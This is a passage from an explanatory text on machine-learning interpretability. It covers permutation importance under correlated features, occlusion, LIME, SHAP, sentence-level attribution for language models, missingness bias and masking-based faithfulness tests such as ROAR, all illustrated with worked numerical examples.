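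A year later, *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests* examined correlation in a simulation with twelve features, four of them correlated with one another at 0.9. These four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Three of the eight independent features had coefficients of −5, −5 and −2, and the other five had coefficients of 0. The correlated features scored too high, partly because of the shuffling and partly because of how trees grow. A tree chooses its first split by evaluating one feature at a time, and the fourth correlated feature scores very well on that test even though it has no effect of its own. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) used the same design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* and found that this feature had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, compared with −0.36 for an independent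 feature with a coefficient of −5.

The inflation depends on at least one feature in the correlated group having a real association with the outcome. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all twelve coefficients to 0 and kept the correlations, the correlated features scored only negligibly higher than the others. The amount of inflation also depended on how many features each split could choose from. With eight instead of one, a split could choose a feature with a real effect over the features correlated with it, and the scores came closer to the order of the coefficients.

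Nicodemus and colleagues doubt that the raised scores of correlated features should always be called "bias". Neighbouring genetic markers are often correlated, and raised scores for a group of neighbours may help a geneticist locate the variant that affects the disease. But the raised scores can also be false signals, as they were for the feature with a coefficient of 0.

### Terms that cancel on real data

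Permutation scores can mislead even for linear models, which did well in the ten-feature simulation. The linear model by Ewald and colleagues outputs X1 − X2, the difference between two identical features. Shuffling X1 changes the output from its usual 0 to the difference between two unrelated values. This difference has a variance of 2, so X1 scores 2, although X1 is unrelated to the target.

Such scores have no upper limit. A model that outputs 10 × (X1 − X2) also predicts 0 for every real row and has the same loss, but X1 scores 200.

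Fitting a model to data can unintentionally produce one like this. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five features. X1 was unrelated to the target, and X2 was X1 plus tiny noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. They trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 70% of the rows. The fitted model included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂.

On unshuffled rows, the X1 and X2 terms nearly cancel, contributing less than a thousandth to a typical prediction. Shuffling X1 breaks this cancellation, which alone adds 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26, to a mean squared error that was 0.01. Both X1 and X2 therefore appear relevant, although neither carries any information about the target.

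The coefficient of 0.36 is probably due to chance. The model can separate the effects of X1 and X2 only through the tiny differences between them, and with 7,000 training rows the standard error of the coefficient is about 1.2. In the ten-feature simulation, x₁ and x₂ differed much more, and the standard error is about 0.02. The linear models there had coefficients close to the true ones, so their scores were right. A linear model therefore gives trustworthy scores for correlated features only if it has enough data to separate their effects. The random forest that Ewald and colleagues trained on the same 7,000 rows did not have this problem with X1 and X2, so the more flexible model does not always give the more misleading scores.

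### When near-copies share the work

Nearly identical features can also make each other look unimportant. Altmann gives the example of predicting heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday. Yesterday's weight is the most important feature until somebody adds a column for today's weight. Some of the forest's trees then split on one column and some on the other, so neither scores as highly as yesterday's weight did alone.

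Because scores scale with squared coefficients, they can fall steeply when columns share a coefficient. Suppose a linear model gives a column a coefficient of 1. If the analyst adds an exact copy and the new model gives each column a coefficient of ½, the predictions stay the same, but each column scores a quarter of the original score. With ten copies at ⅒ each, every column scores a hundredth of the original, and the ten scores add up to only a tenth. Many training methods encourage this sharing. For example, one common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which is half as large for two coefficients of ½ as for a single coefficient of 1.

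Correlated features can all have a permutation score of 0 even when the classifier depends on each of them. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are exact copies of the label, and the classifier outputs whichever value most of them have. It is always right. Shuffling one column changes no predictions, because the other two still match the label and form a majority, so all three features score 0. The classifier still depends on each feature, because changing one flips the output when the other two disagree, although they never disagree in real rows.

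The same three columns can also produce scores that are too high. Suppose another classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of the features are 1. It also gets every real row right, because three is odd and zero is even. Changing any single feature flips its output, so shuffling one column makes half the predictions wrong, and each feature scores 0.50. Two classifiers with perfect accuracy on the same data thus have total scores of 0 and 1.5.

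According to the scikit-learn user guide, correlated features get low scores because the model can still get the shuffled feature's information from the other feature. This is true only if the model already uses the other feature, because permutation importance never retrains the model. A classifier that uses only X1 loses all its predictive information when X1 is shuffled, even if the dataset contains copies of X1.

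scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* acknowledges that the effect depends on the model, and shows a case in which dilution is almost complete. The data describe 569 breast tumours by 30 measurements of their cell nuclei, and the label is whether the tumour is malignant. Many of the measurements are near-copies. The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus, for example, all reflect its size. A forest of 100 trees classifies 97% of the held-out tumours correctly. But shuffling any one column lowers its accuracy on the training rows by at most 0.012, or about five tumours out of 426. On the held-out rows, the scores look like chance. Read naively, they mean that the forest predicts well from thirty features that don't matter.

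The forest's design makes this more likely. At each split, the forest considers only five randomly chosen columns, so different trees end up using different measures of size. Shuffling the radius causes errors in some trees, but the others can outvote them. The low scores correctly show that the forest can do without any one of these columns, but they don't show that it can do without all of them.

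scikit-learn then sorts the columns into clusters of similar ones, keeps one from each cluster and trains a new forest. This forest also classifies 97% of the held-out tumours correctly, which shows that the discarded columns added little. The scores that it gives to the remaining columns describe the new forest, though, not the old one.

### Too high or too low

Correlation raised the forests' scores in the simulations but lowered them for the tumours, so the strength of the correlation alone does not determine the direction of the change. Altmann simulated an outcome that was the sum of four features and some noise, with correlations between the first two of up to 0.99. When the correlation was above 0.5, the forests gave the correlated pair an average rank of about 1.5 and the other two about 3.5, although all four had the same coefficient. The forests still ranked the pair first at 0.99,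 when the two features were almost copies. Support vector machines, another flexible type of model, overranked the pair less strongly, and linear models did not clearly rank either pair higher.

The two cases use different standards of comparison. In Altmann's equation, each of the two features has its own coefficient, so the natural comparison is with an independent feature that has the same coefficient. In the weight example, the second column adds almost no new information, so the comparison is with the first column's score before the second was added.

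A single forest's scores can fail both standards. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly the same, an analyst could replace them with one column whose coefficient is 2, and in a linear model that column would score four times as high as x₃. If a forest scores each of x₁ and x₂ at 1.5 times the score of x₃, it overstates their importance as separate features and does not show how much the pair matters together.

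Avoiding impossible rows would not restore the importance that correlated features lose. Drawing new values that fit the rest of the row keeps the model close to its training data, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features. Retraining without the feature has a similar effect. When Altmann removed one of the two features correlated at 0.99 and retrained the forest, it relied on the other feature instead, and the error hardly changed.

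The direction of the distortion matters most to analysts who use the scores to discard features. A common procedure removes the feature with the lowest score, retrains the model and repeats. Hooker and colleagues warn that if correlated features score too high, this procedure can keep a group of correlated features that are each weak predictors and discard independent features that predict better. If near-copies score too low, removing one feature at a time is fairly safe, because the remaining copies gain importance as others are removed. Removing all the low-scoring features at once is riskier, and in the tumour data it could delete every measurement of size because the forest had so many of them.

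## Explaining single predictions by changing the input

Permutation scores are averages over a whole table. An attribution instead explains a single prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application. To get one, an analyst changes parts of the input and sees how the output changes.

### Three choices

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including permutation importance, work by removing features from a model and measuring the effect. Three choices define each method.

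Explaining a prediction by removing features involves three choices. The first is how to remove a feature. Most classifiers can't process an input with a gap in it, so the analyst has to replace the removed feature with something, such as a grey patch or a value from another row. The second is which output to watch, such as the probability of one class or the loss. The third is how to summarise the results. An input with d features has 2ᵈ subsets that the analyst could keep, which is far too many to examine individually, so most methods condense the resulting outputs into one score per feature.

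| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | value from another row | loss on the whole dataset | remove one feature at a time |
| Occlusion | grey patch or zeros | one prediction | remove one feature at a time |
| LIME, for images | grey patch | one prediction | fit a linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | values from other rows | one prediction | Shapley value |

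The analyst can combine these choices freely, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods that way.

Removal is not always complete. Blurring part of a photo leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. LIME's software for tables replaces a category with a random different one, so "removing" the value of a yes-or-no feature always switches it to the opposite one.

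The choice of output matters most when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier calls a sarcastic review positive because it contains the word "superb". The word gets a high score if the analyst measures the probability of "positive", but a negative score if she measures how well the prediction fits the true label, because the prediction would be better without it. As Ewald and colleagues note, SHAP values depend on the prediction and not on the true label, so a high value doesn't mean the feature helped the classifier get the answer right.

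### Covering a patch

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether their image classifier recognised objects or guessed from the surroundings. They covered part of a photo with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated. This gave them a map of how much the prediction suffered at each position. If u(S) is the output when the analyst keeps only the features in the set S, the score of patch i is:

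score of i = u(all patches) − u(all patches except i)

In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the most active feature map in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. An analyst who looked only at that feature map would have misjudged what the prediction depended on.

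The size of the patch affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photo of a cat and a dog, and found 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions of the photo raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because they contained evidence for another class. Patches that are too small can make important features look unimportant, which is a more serious problem than a rough map. For example, if the classifier can recognise a dog by either its ears or its muzzle, covering only one of them barely changes the score.

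### A review of three words

The same thing happens with text. Suppose a classifier reads the review "superb, moving, slow" and estimates the probability that it is positive. The analyst removes words by deleting them, and gets these outputs:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| slow | 0.40 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| moving | 0.90 |
| superb, slow | 0.80 |
| moving, slow | 0.80 |
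| superb, moving | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.80 |

Deleting either "superb" or "moving" from the full review leaves the probability at 0.80, so each word scores 0. Deleting "slow" raises the probability to 0.90, so it scores −0.10. According to these scores, only the negative word matters. Each score correctly describes the effect of deleting that word, but together they do not explain why the classifier classifies the review as positive.

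Adding each word to an empty review has the opposite problem. "Superb" and "moving" then score 0.40 each and "slow" scores −0.10, for a total of 0.70. But the model's output for the full review is only 0.30 higher than for the empty one. The total is too high because it includes the same increase twice, once for "superb" and once for "moving".

### Fitting a small linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many combinations of features and fits a simple model to the results. It works as follows:

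1. The analyst divides the input x into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. She creates N altered versions of the input. For each one, she randomly picks how many parts to keep and then which ones. She deletes the other words or greys out the other superpixels.
3. She runs the classifier f on each altered version z and records the probability f(z).
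4. She gives each version a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
5. She fits a linear model g to the recorded probabilities, using at most K parts of the input. Its coefficients are the scores.

Formally, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

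Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the version z keeps, and Ω is a complexity penalty that enforces the limit of K parts.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but the explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such words are shortcuts that the high accuracy had not revealed.

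LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that calls sepia-toned photos "retro". The tone is a property of the whole photo, so no set of superpixels explains the prediction. A linear model also can't represent a classifier that is strongly non-linear even close to the input, but the analyst can detect this by checking how well g fits the altered versions.

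In the three-word review, LIME gives credit to both positive words. If the analyst uses all eight versions with equal weight and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.20 for "superb", 0.20 for "moving" and −0.10 for "slow", with a constant of 0.60. For the full review, the linear model predicts 0.90 but the classifier's output is 0.80, because a sum of separate word scores can't express that either positive word is enough on its own.

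### How wide a neighbourhood

These coefficients depend on the width σ. Suppose that D² is simply the number of deleted words. The coefficient of "superb" is then:

| Width σ | Score of "superb" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| very large | 0.20 |

"Moving" gets the same scores, while "slow" stays at −0.10. When the neighbourhood is narrow, versions with a single deletion get most of the weight in the fit, so LIME gives nearly the same scores as occlusion. With a wide neighbourhood, LIME averages over larger deletions too, including those that remove both positive words. Neither set of scores is wrong, but they measure the effects of different deletions, so readers need to know the width to interpret them.

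Real explanations can change just as much. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a prediction about the same wine with three widths and got very different results. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. This can happen because the altered versions have so little weight that the penalty on the coefficients outweighs any improvement in fit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies, so a feature can count for a prediction at one width and against it at another.

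No neighbourhood width avoids all of these problems. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that widening the neighbourhood makes explanations more stable from run to run but less accurate near the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths, which keep the coefficients from vanishing, but also shows that with a large enough width every altered version of the input has about the same weight, so the explanation is hardly local. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a strongly non-linear classifier needs a narrow neighbourhood, but analysts usually don't know the shape of a black-box classifier's decision surface in advance.

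### Splitting the credit over all orders

SHAP summarizes each feature's effect on a prediction with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings when what each member adds depends on who else is there. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all orders in which an analyst could reveal the features to the model.

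Three words have six possible orders. "Superb" raises the probability by 0.40 if it comes before "moving" and doesn't change it if it comes after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the Shapley value of "superb" is the average, 0.20. "Moving" also gets 0.20. "Slow" lowers the probability by 0.10 in every order, so it gets −0.10. The values add up to 0.30, which is the difference in probability between the full review and the empty one.

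The general formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For "superb", it is 1/3 when no word comes before it, 1/6 when only "moving" does, 1/6 when only "slow" does, and 1/3 when both do. The value is therefore

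1/3 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.20

To compute u(S) for tabular data, SHAP averages the model's output over replacement values for the missing features. The analyst can draw these values independently of the features she keeps or from their distribution given those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options agree in general only when the features are independent.

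The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that meet four requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with every feature removed. Two features that contribute equally to every subset must get the same score, and a feature that never changes the output must get zero. If the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in the two models.

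Covert and colleagues point out that removing one feature at a time meets all of these requirements except the first. So the case for Shapley values over occlusion depends on whether the scores need to add up, as they do when an analyst wants to divide a prediction among its causes. If she wants to know what would happen without a particular word, the Shapley value of 0.20 for "superb" is misleading, because deleting the word doesn't change the prediction. The value also depends on how many similar words there are. If the review contained a third word that could produce the prediction on its own, each of the three would get only 0.13.

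Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1. Removing one symptom at a time gives each a score of −3, because the sickness score rises from 2 to 5. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, which included LIME. But Lundberg and Lee had asked them to share out a total, which favours a method whose scores add up to that total.

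### Queries and sampling error

Occlusion needs only 21 queries to the classifier for an input with 20 parts. Computing exact Shapley values for the same input requires an output for each of the 1,048,576 subsets of its parts. For tabular data, each of those outputs is an average over replacement rows, so using 100 rows multiplies the number of queries by 100.

Analysts therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample, which they can do by averaging the contributions over random orders. In the three-word review, "superb" contributes either 0.40 or 0 in each order, with a standard deviation of 0.20. An average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02, and reducing that to 0.002 takes 10,000 orders.

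Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer queries. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weights with ones that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every subset. A version that keeps k of the d parts has the weight

(d − 1) / [ (d choose k) × k × (d − k) ]

where "d choose k" is the number of ways to pick k parts. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. There is no width to choose. With 15 parts, a version that keeps 14 has a weight of 1/15, and so does a version that keeps only one, while a version that keeps seven has a weight of about 0.00004. LIME would give the version with one part left much less weight than the version with one part missing.

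Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. They said LIME's weights made it fairly robust to sampling noise, but later researchers have mostly disagreed. According to *Green LIME*, the most frequent criticism of LIME is that its results change from run to run. The weights can contribute to this because many of the altered versions are so far from the input that they barely count. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) repeated explanations of a restaurant review with 29 distinct words and found that the scores varied more when LIME used few altered versions. An analyst can check for this variation by running LIME several times with different random samples.

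More samples make each method's scores more stable but don't make the methods agree. Lundberg and Lee estimated one feature's score 200 times at each of several sample sizes and found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

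### Deleting sentences from a prompt

People can use the same approach on a language model that they can access only through a company's interface. They delete sentences from the prompt and compare the new answer with the original. Because the output is text instead of a probability, they need a way to measure how much of the original answer remains. The answer may also vary between runs of the same prompt, so people who make only one comparison can mistake this variation for the effect of a deletion.

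Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues adapted LIME to this setting in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) by deleting combinations of prompt sentences and scoring each deletion by how much the new answer degrades. They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had to write a person's biography using only a list of facts in the prompt.

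To check an explanation of one sentence in the biography, they ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with all the others. Another model scored how strongly each new text implied the original sentence, from 0 to 1. If the selection is good, the first text should score high and the second low.

| How the facts were selected | Gap between the two scores, Llama | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
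| LIME | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| The model's own account | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Trained interpreter | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Random | −0.24 | −0.28 |

LIME clearly did better than random selection. Asking the model which facts it had used worked less well than LIME for Llama but slightly better for Gemma. These gaps are a rough measure, because a method that selects more facts will tend to do better in both runs. Even without the facts that LIME selected, Llama's text scored 0.53. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that models can fill in plausible details from memory. The scoring may also contribute, because it ignores the judge's "neutral" verdict and compares only "implies" with "contradicts", so a text that omits the fact need not score near zero.

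The main drawback of LIME here is the number of queries it needs. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, which allows 32,768 combinations, so Rezaee and colleagues capped the number at 1,000 queries per prompt. To reduce the number of queries further, they trained a small interpreter network to predict which prompt sentences matter for a given sentence of the answer. Training took 20,000 queries, as many as LIME needs for 20 prompts, and the trained interpreter needs no more. Its gaps were close to LIME's in the table, but when Rezaee and colleagues measured the similarity of the texts instead, the gap for Llama was 0.02, compared with 0.30 for LIME. They attribute LIME's advantage on that measure to overlapping wording. The interpreter also predicts from patterns in other prompts and answers instead of testing the prompt it explains, so it could miss an unusual dependence that a deletion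 would reveal.

Long answers raise another problem, because a language model also builds on what it has already written. Suppose a prompt says that Ben was born in 1990 and that anyone over 30 pays full fare. The model writes "Ben is 36", then "He pays full fare". If an analyst deletes the birth year from the prompt but keeps "Ben is 36", the model may be just as likely to write "He pays full fare", so the birth year seems irrelevant to that sentence.

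Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, correct for this by tracing influence through the earlier text. For each generated sentence, they score the influence of every sentence before it, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt and add up the results. If "He pays full fare" depends 70% on "Ben is 36" and 30% on the fare rule, and "Ben is 36" depends only on the birth year, the fare rule gets 0.3 and the birth year gets 0.7, instead of the 0 it would get from direct influence alone.

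They tested this on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three multi-step reasoning datasets. Tracing improved the attributions by up to 40% on average and 134% at best. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the calculation stable, but it also hides any sentence in the prompt that made the answer less likely. Rezaee and colleagues, who use LIME, let the model rewrite its whole answer after each deletion. This captures indirect influence without tracing it, because "Ben is 36" can then change too.

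## When masked images and text are unlike the training data

Occlusion and LIME replace part of a classifier's input to measure what the classifier does without it. The classifier may react to the grey patch or placeholder word used as the replacement, as well as to the loss of the original content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photo of a freight car, which a classifier recognised with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.39, while greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results mean that the background matters more to the classifier than the car.

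The classifier may use the background, since freight cars usually stand on tracks. But when Agarwal and Nguyen filled the same regions with realistic scenery instead of grey, the probability fell less, so the grey itself caused part of the original drop.

### Photos that turn into crosswords

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias, the distortion in a model's predictions caused by how an analyst represents missing features. They studied it by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel.

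The network classified a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword puzzle. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of every photo at random, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Blacking out a quarter of a photo was enough to leave the predictions with little relation to what the photo showed.

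LIME's explanations depended heavily on the filler colour. Jain and colleagues computed them with eight filler colours and compared the highest-scoring squares for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. The researchers then tried a standard test, which removes the squares that an explanation ranks highest and checks how soon the prediction changes. Random explanations did about as well as LIME's, because removing any squares was enough to change the prediction.

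A vision transformer, another type of image network, takes in an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting them black. The transformer often kept its prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and its LIME explanations now clearly beat random ones. But dropping patches requires access to the network's internals, so an analyst can't do it with a company's online classifier, which accepts only complete images.

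Transformers have the same problem when the analyst does paint the patches black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out patches away from the tumour, the answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. To measure the bias over a whole dataset, they use a formula that compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

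missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class c, and q(c) is the same share for masked inputs. If masking lowers the share of "tumor" predictions from 50% to 10%, the bias is 0.37. If the shares stay the same, it is 0. A positive value doesn't always indicate a fault. When masks hide nearly all the evidence, the best guess is the most common class, so even an ideal classifier's predictions would shift towards it. A positive value is stronger evidence of a fault when the masks avoid the relevant region, and Sridhar and colleagues report that the skew towards "healthy" persists when the masks spare the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

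### Placeholder words

Masking text causes similar problems. When every word is masked, a classifier should do as well as one that always guesses the most common class. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found that language models fine-tuned in the usual way did worse.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered sentences are for a language model. They took sentences from film reviews and altered the words that an attribution method ranked highest. An altered sentence counted as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small open model, with ranges covering three attribution methods.

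| What happened to the important words | Sentences out of distribution |
|---|---|
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% |
| Erased | 20–81% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1–11% |

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure never exceeded 2.3%, however the words were altered. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model as well as the replacement. The figure may be low partly because the measure is relative to each model. If a model assigns low probability to many ordinary reviews, an altered review has to be very strange to stand out.

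### What a score owes to the random seed

The usual reason given for distrusting explanations based on strange inputs comes from Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of the permutation studies), Erhan and colleagues (2018). In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, they argue that when a classifier gets worse on masked images, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

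In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model. The analyst replaced some features and the output changed, so the replacement caused the change. The output might have been different if the model had been trained on masked inputs, but then it would have been a different model. They conclude that the objection to unfamiliar inputs needs a better argument.

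Hase and colleagues argue that someone who hears that a word was "important" to a prediction will assume that the model learned from its data to treat the word as evidence. The score should therefore depend on the training data and the training method, not on the model's random initial weights or on technical settings that nobody chose with explanations in mind. But when an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's response depends heavily on those weights and settings, because no data corrected it. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people take them to convey.

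One example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a mask token. Each input is only one word long, so every explanation compares the prediction with the same number, the classifier's output for the mask token alone. The dictionary contains no mask token, so the classifier never learned what that output should be.

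Suppose two such classifiers are trained identically except for the random seed. Both give "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 95% probability of being negative, but they respond differently to the mask. A word's score is the drop in the probability of the predicted class when the word is masked.

| Classifier | Mask's probability of being positive | Score of "superb" | Score of "dreadful" |
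|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second seed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The classifiers agree on both words, yet the second classifier's scores suggest that "superb" hardly matters. Each score correctly measures the effect of masking the word, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of what the classifier learned about "superb".

The argument depends on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues suggest but do not test. The argument also matters less to someone interested in functional dependence. For example, a security tester worried about strange inputs wants to know how this classifier responds to them, whatever the reason.

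### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using two datasets. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and SNLI consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. For each dataset, they trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, two widely used language models, with different random seeds. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Each method removed the same words, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the method.

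Of the five methods, the two best were replacing words with a mask token and hiding them from the model's attention. Cutting the words out and closing up the sentence lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the best method did. Setting a word's internal vector to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than a mask token did. The fifth method, which averaged the prediction over a language model's plausible replacements for the missing words, was often more than 10 points worse than the best.

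That last result is surprising, because plausible words should produce the most natural sentences. But accuracy is only an indirect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Both "wonderful" and "boring" fit naturally in "the film was ___", so a plausible replacement may point to the wrong label, whereas a mask token adds no evidence of its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence against zero vectors than against plausible words.

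### Tests that use the same masked inputs

Researchers often judge an explanation by deleting the features that it calls important and checking whether the prediction changes. Two common measures do this. Let f be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

sufficiency = f(full input) − f(important features only)

comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input without the important features)

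An explanation scores well when its sufficiency value is low, meaning the chosen features are enough to keep the model confident, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning the model loses confidence without them. Hase and colleagues average each measure over explanations of several lengths, keeping between 5% and 50% of the words for sufficiency.

For the review "superb, moving, slow", which the classifier gave an 80% probability of being positive, the measures work out as follows:

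| Words called important | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| superb | −0.10 | 0 |
| superb, moving | −0.10 | 0.40 |

Each explanation is sufficient. The negative value means the classifier is more confident without "slow". Only the second explanation is comprehensive, because "moving" keeps the probability at 0.80 when "superb" is removed.

Both measures require running the model on the same kind of altered input that caused the original problem. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on masked text. For each prediction, they tried many random selections of words and kept the one with the best score. On SNLI, the average sufficiency, where lower is better, was −1.5 points for the ordinary models and 15.4 for those trained on masked text, so the ordinary models looked much easier to explain. They attribute the gap to the unfamiliar inputs, which make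 it easier to find a few words that push an ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1. Choosing a model because it scores well on these measures would therefore be a mistake.

Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of deleting the top-ranked words outright. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours explanations with higher scores overall. If one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, both rank the words identically. But the test keeps an average of 80% of the words for the first method and 20% for the second, so the first will seem to have found more sufficient evidence. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the average share of kept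 words the same. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still sets the vectors of the dropped words to zero, one of the replacements that Hase and colleagues found did badly.

### Removing and retraining

Sara Hooker's team proposed a way to take the unfamiliarity out of such tests. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works like this:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
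2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with that of a network trained on images with random pixels replaced.

If an attribution method finds the important pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. The new network was trained on many images with missing pixels, so such images resemble its training data.

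A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photos correctly. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered photos therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network couldn't use it.

Sara Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

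In ROAR tests on three image datasets, three popular attribution methods did no better than random. All three use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel and require access to the network's internals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

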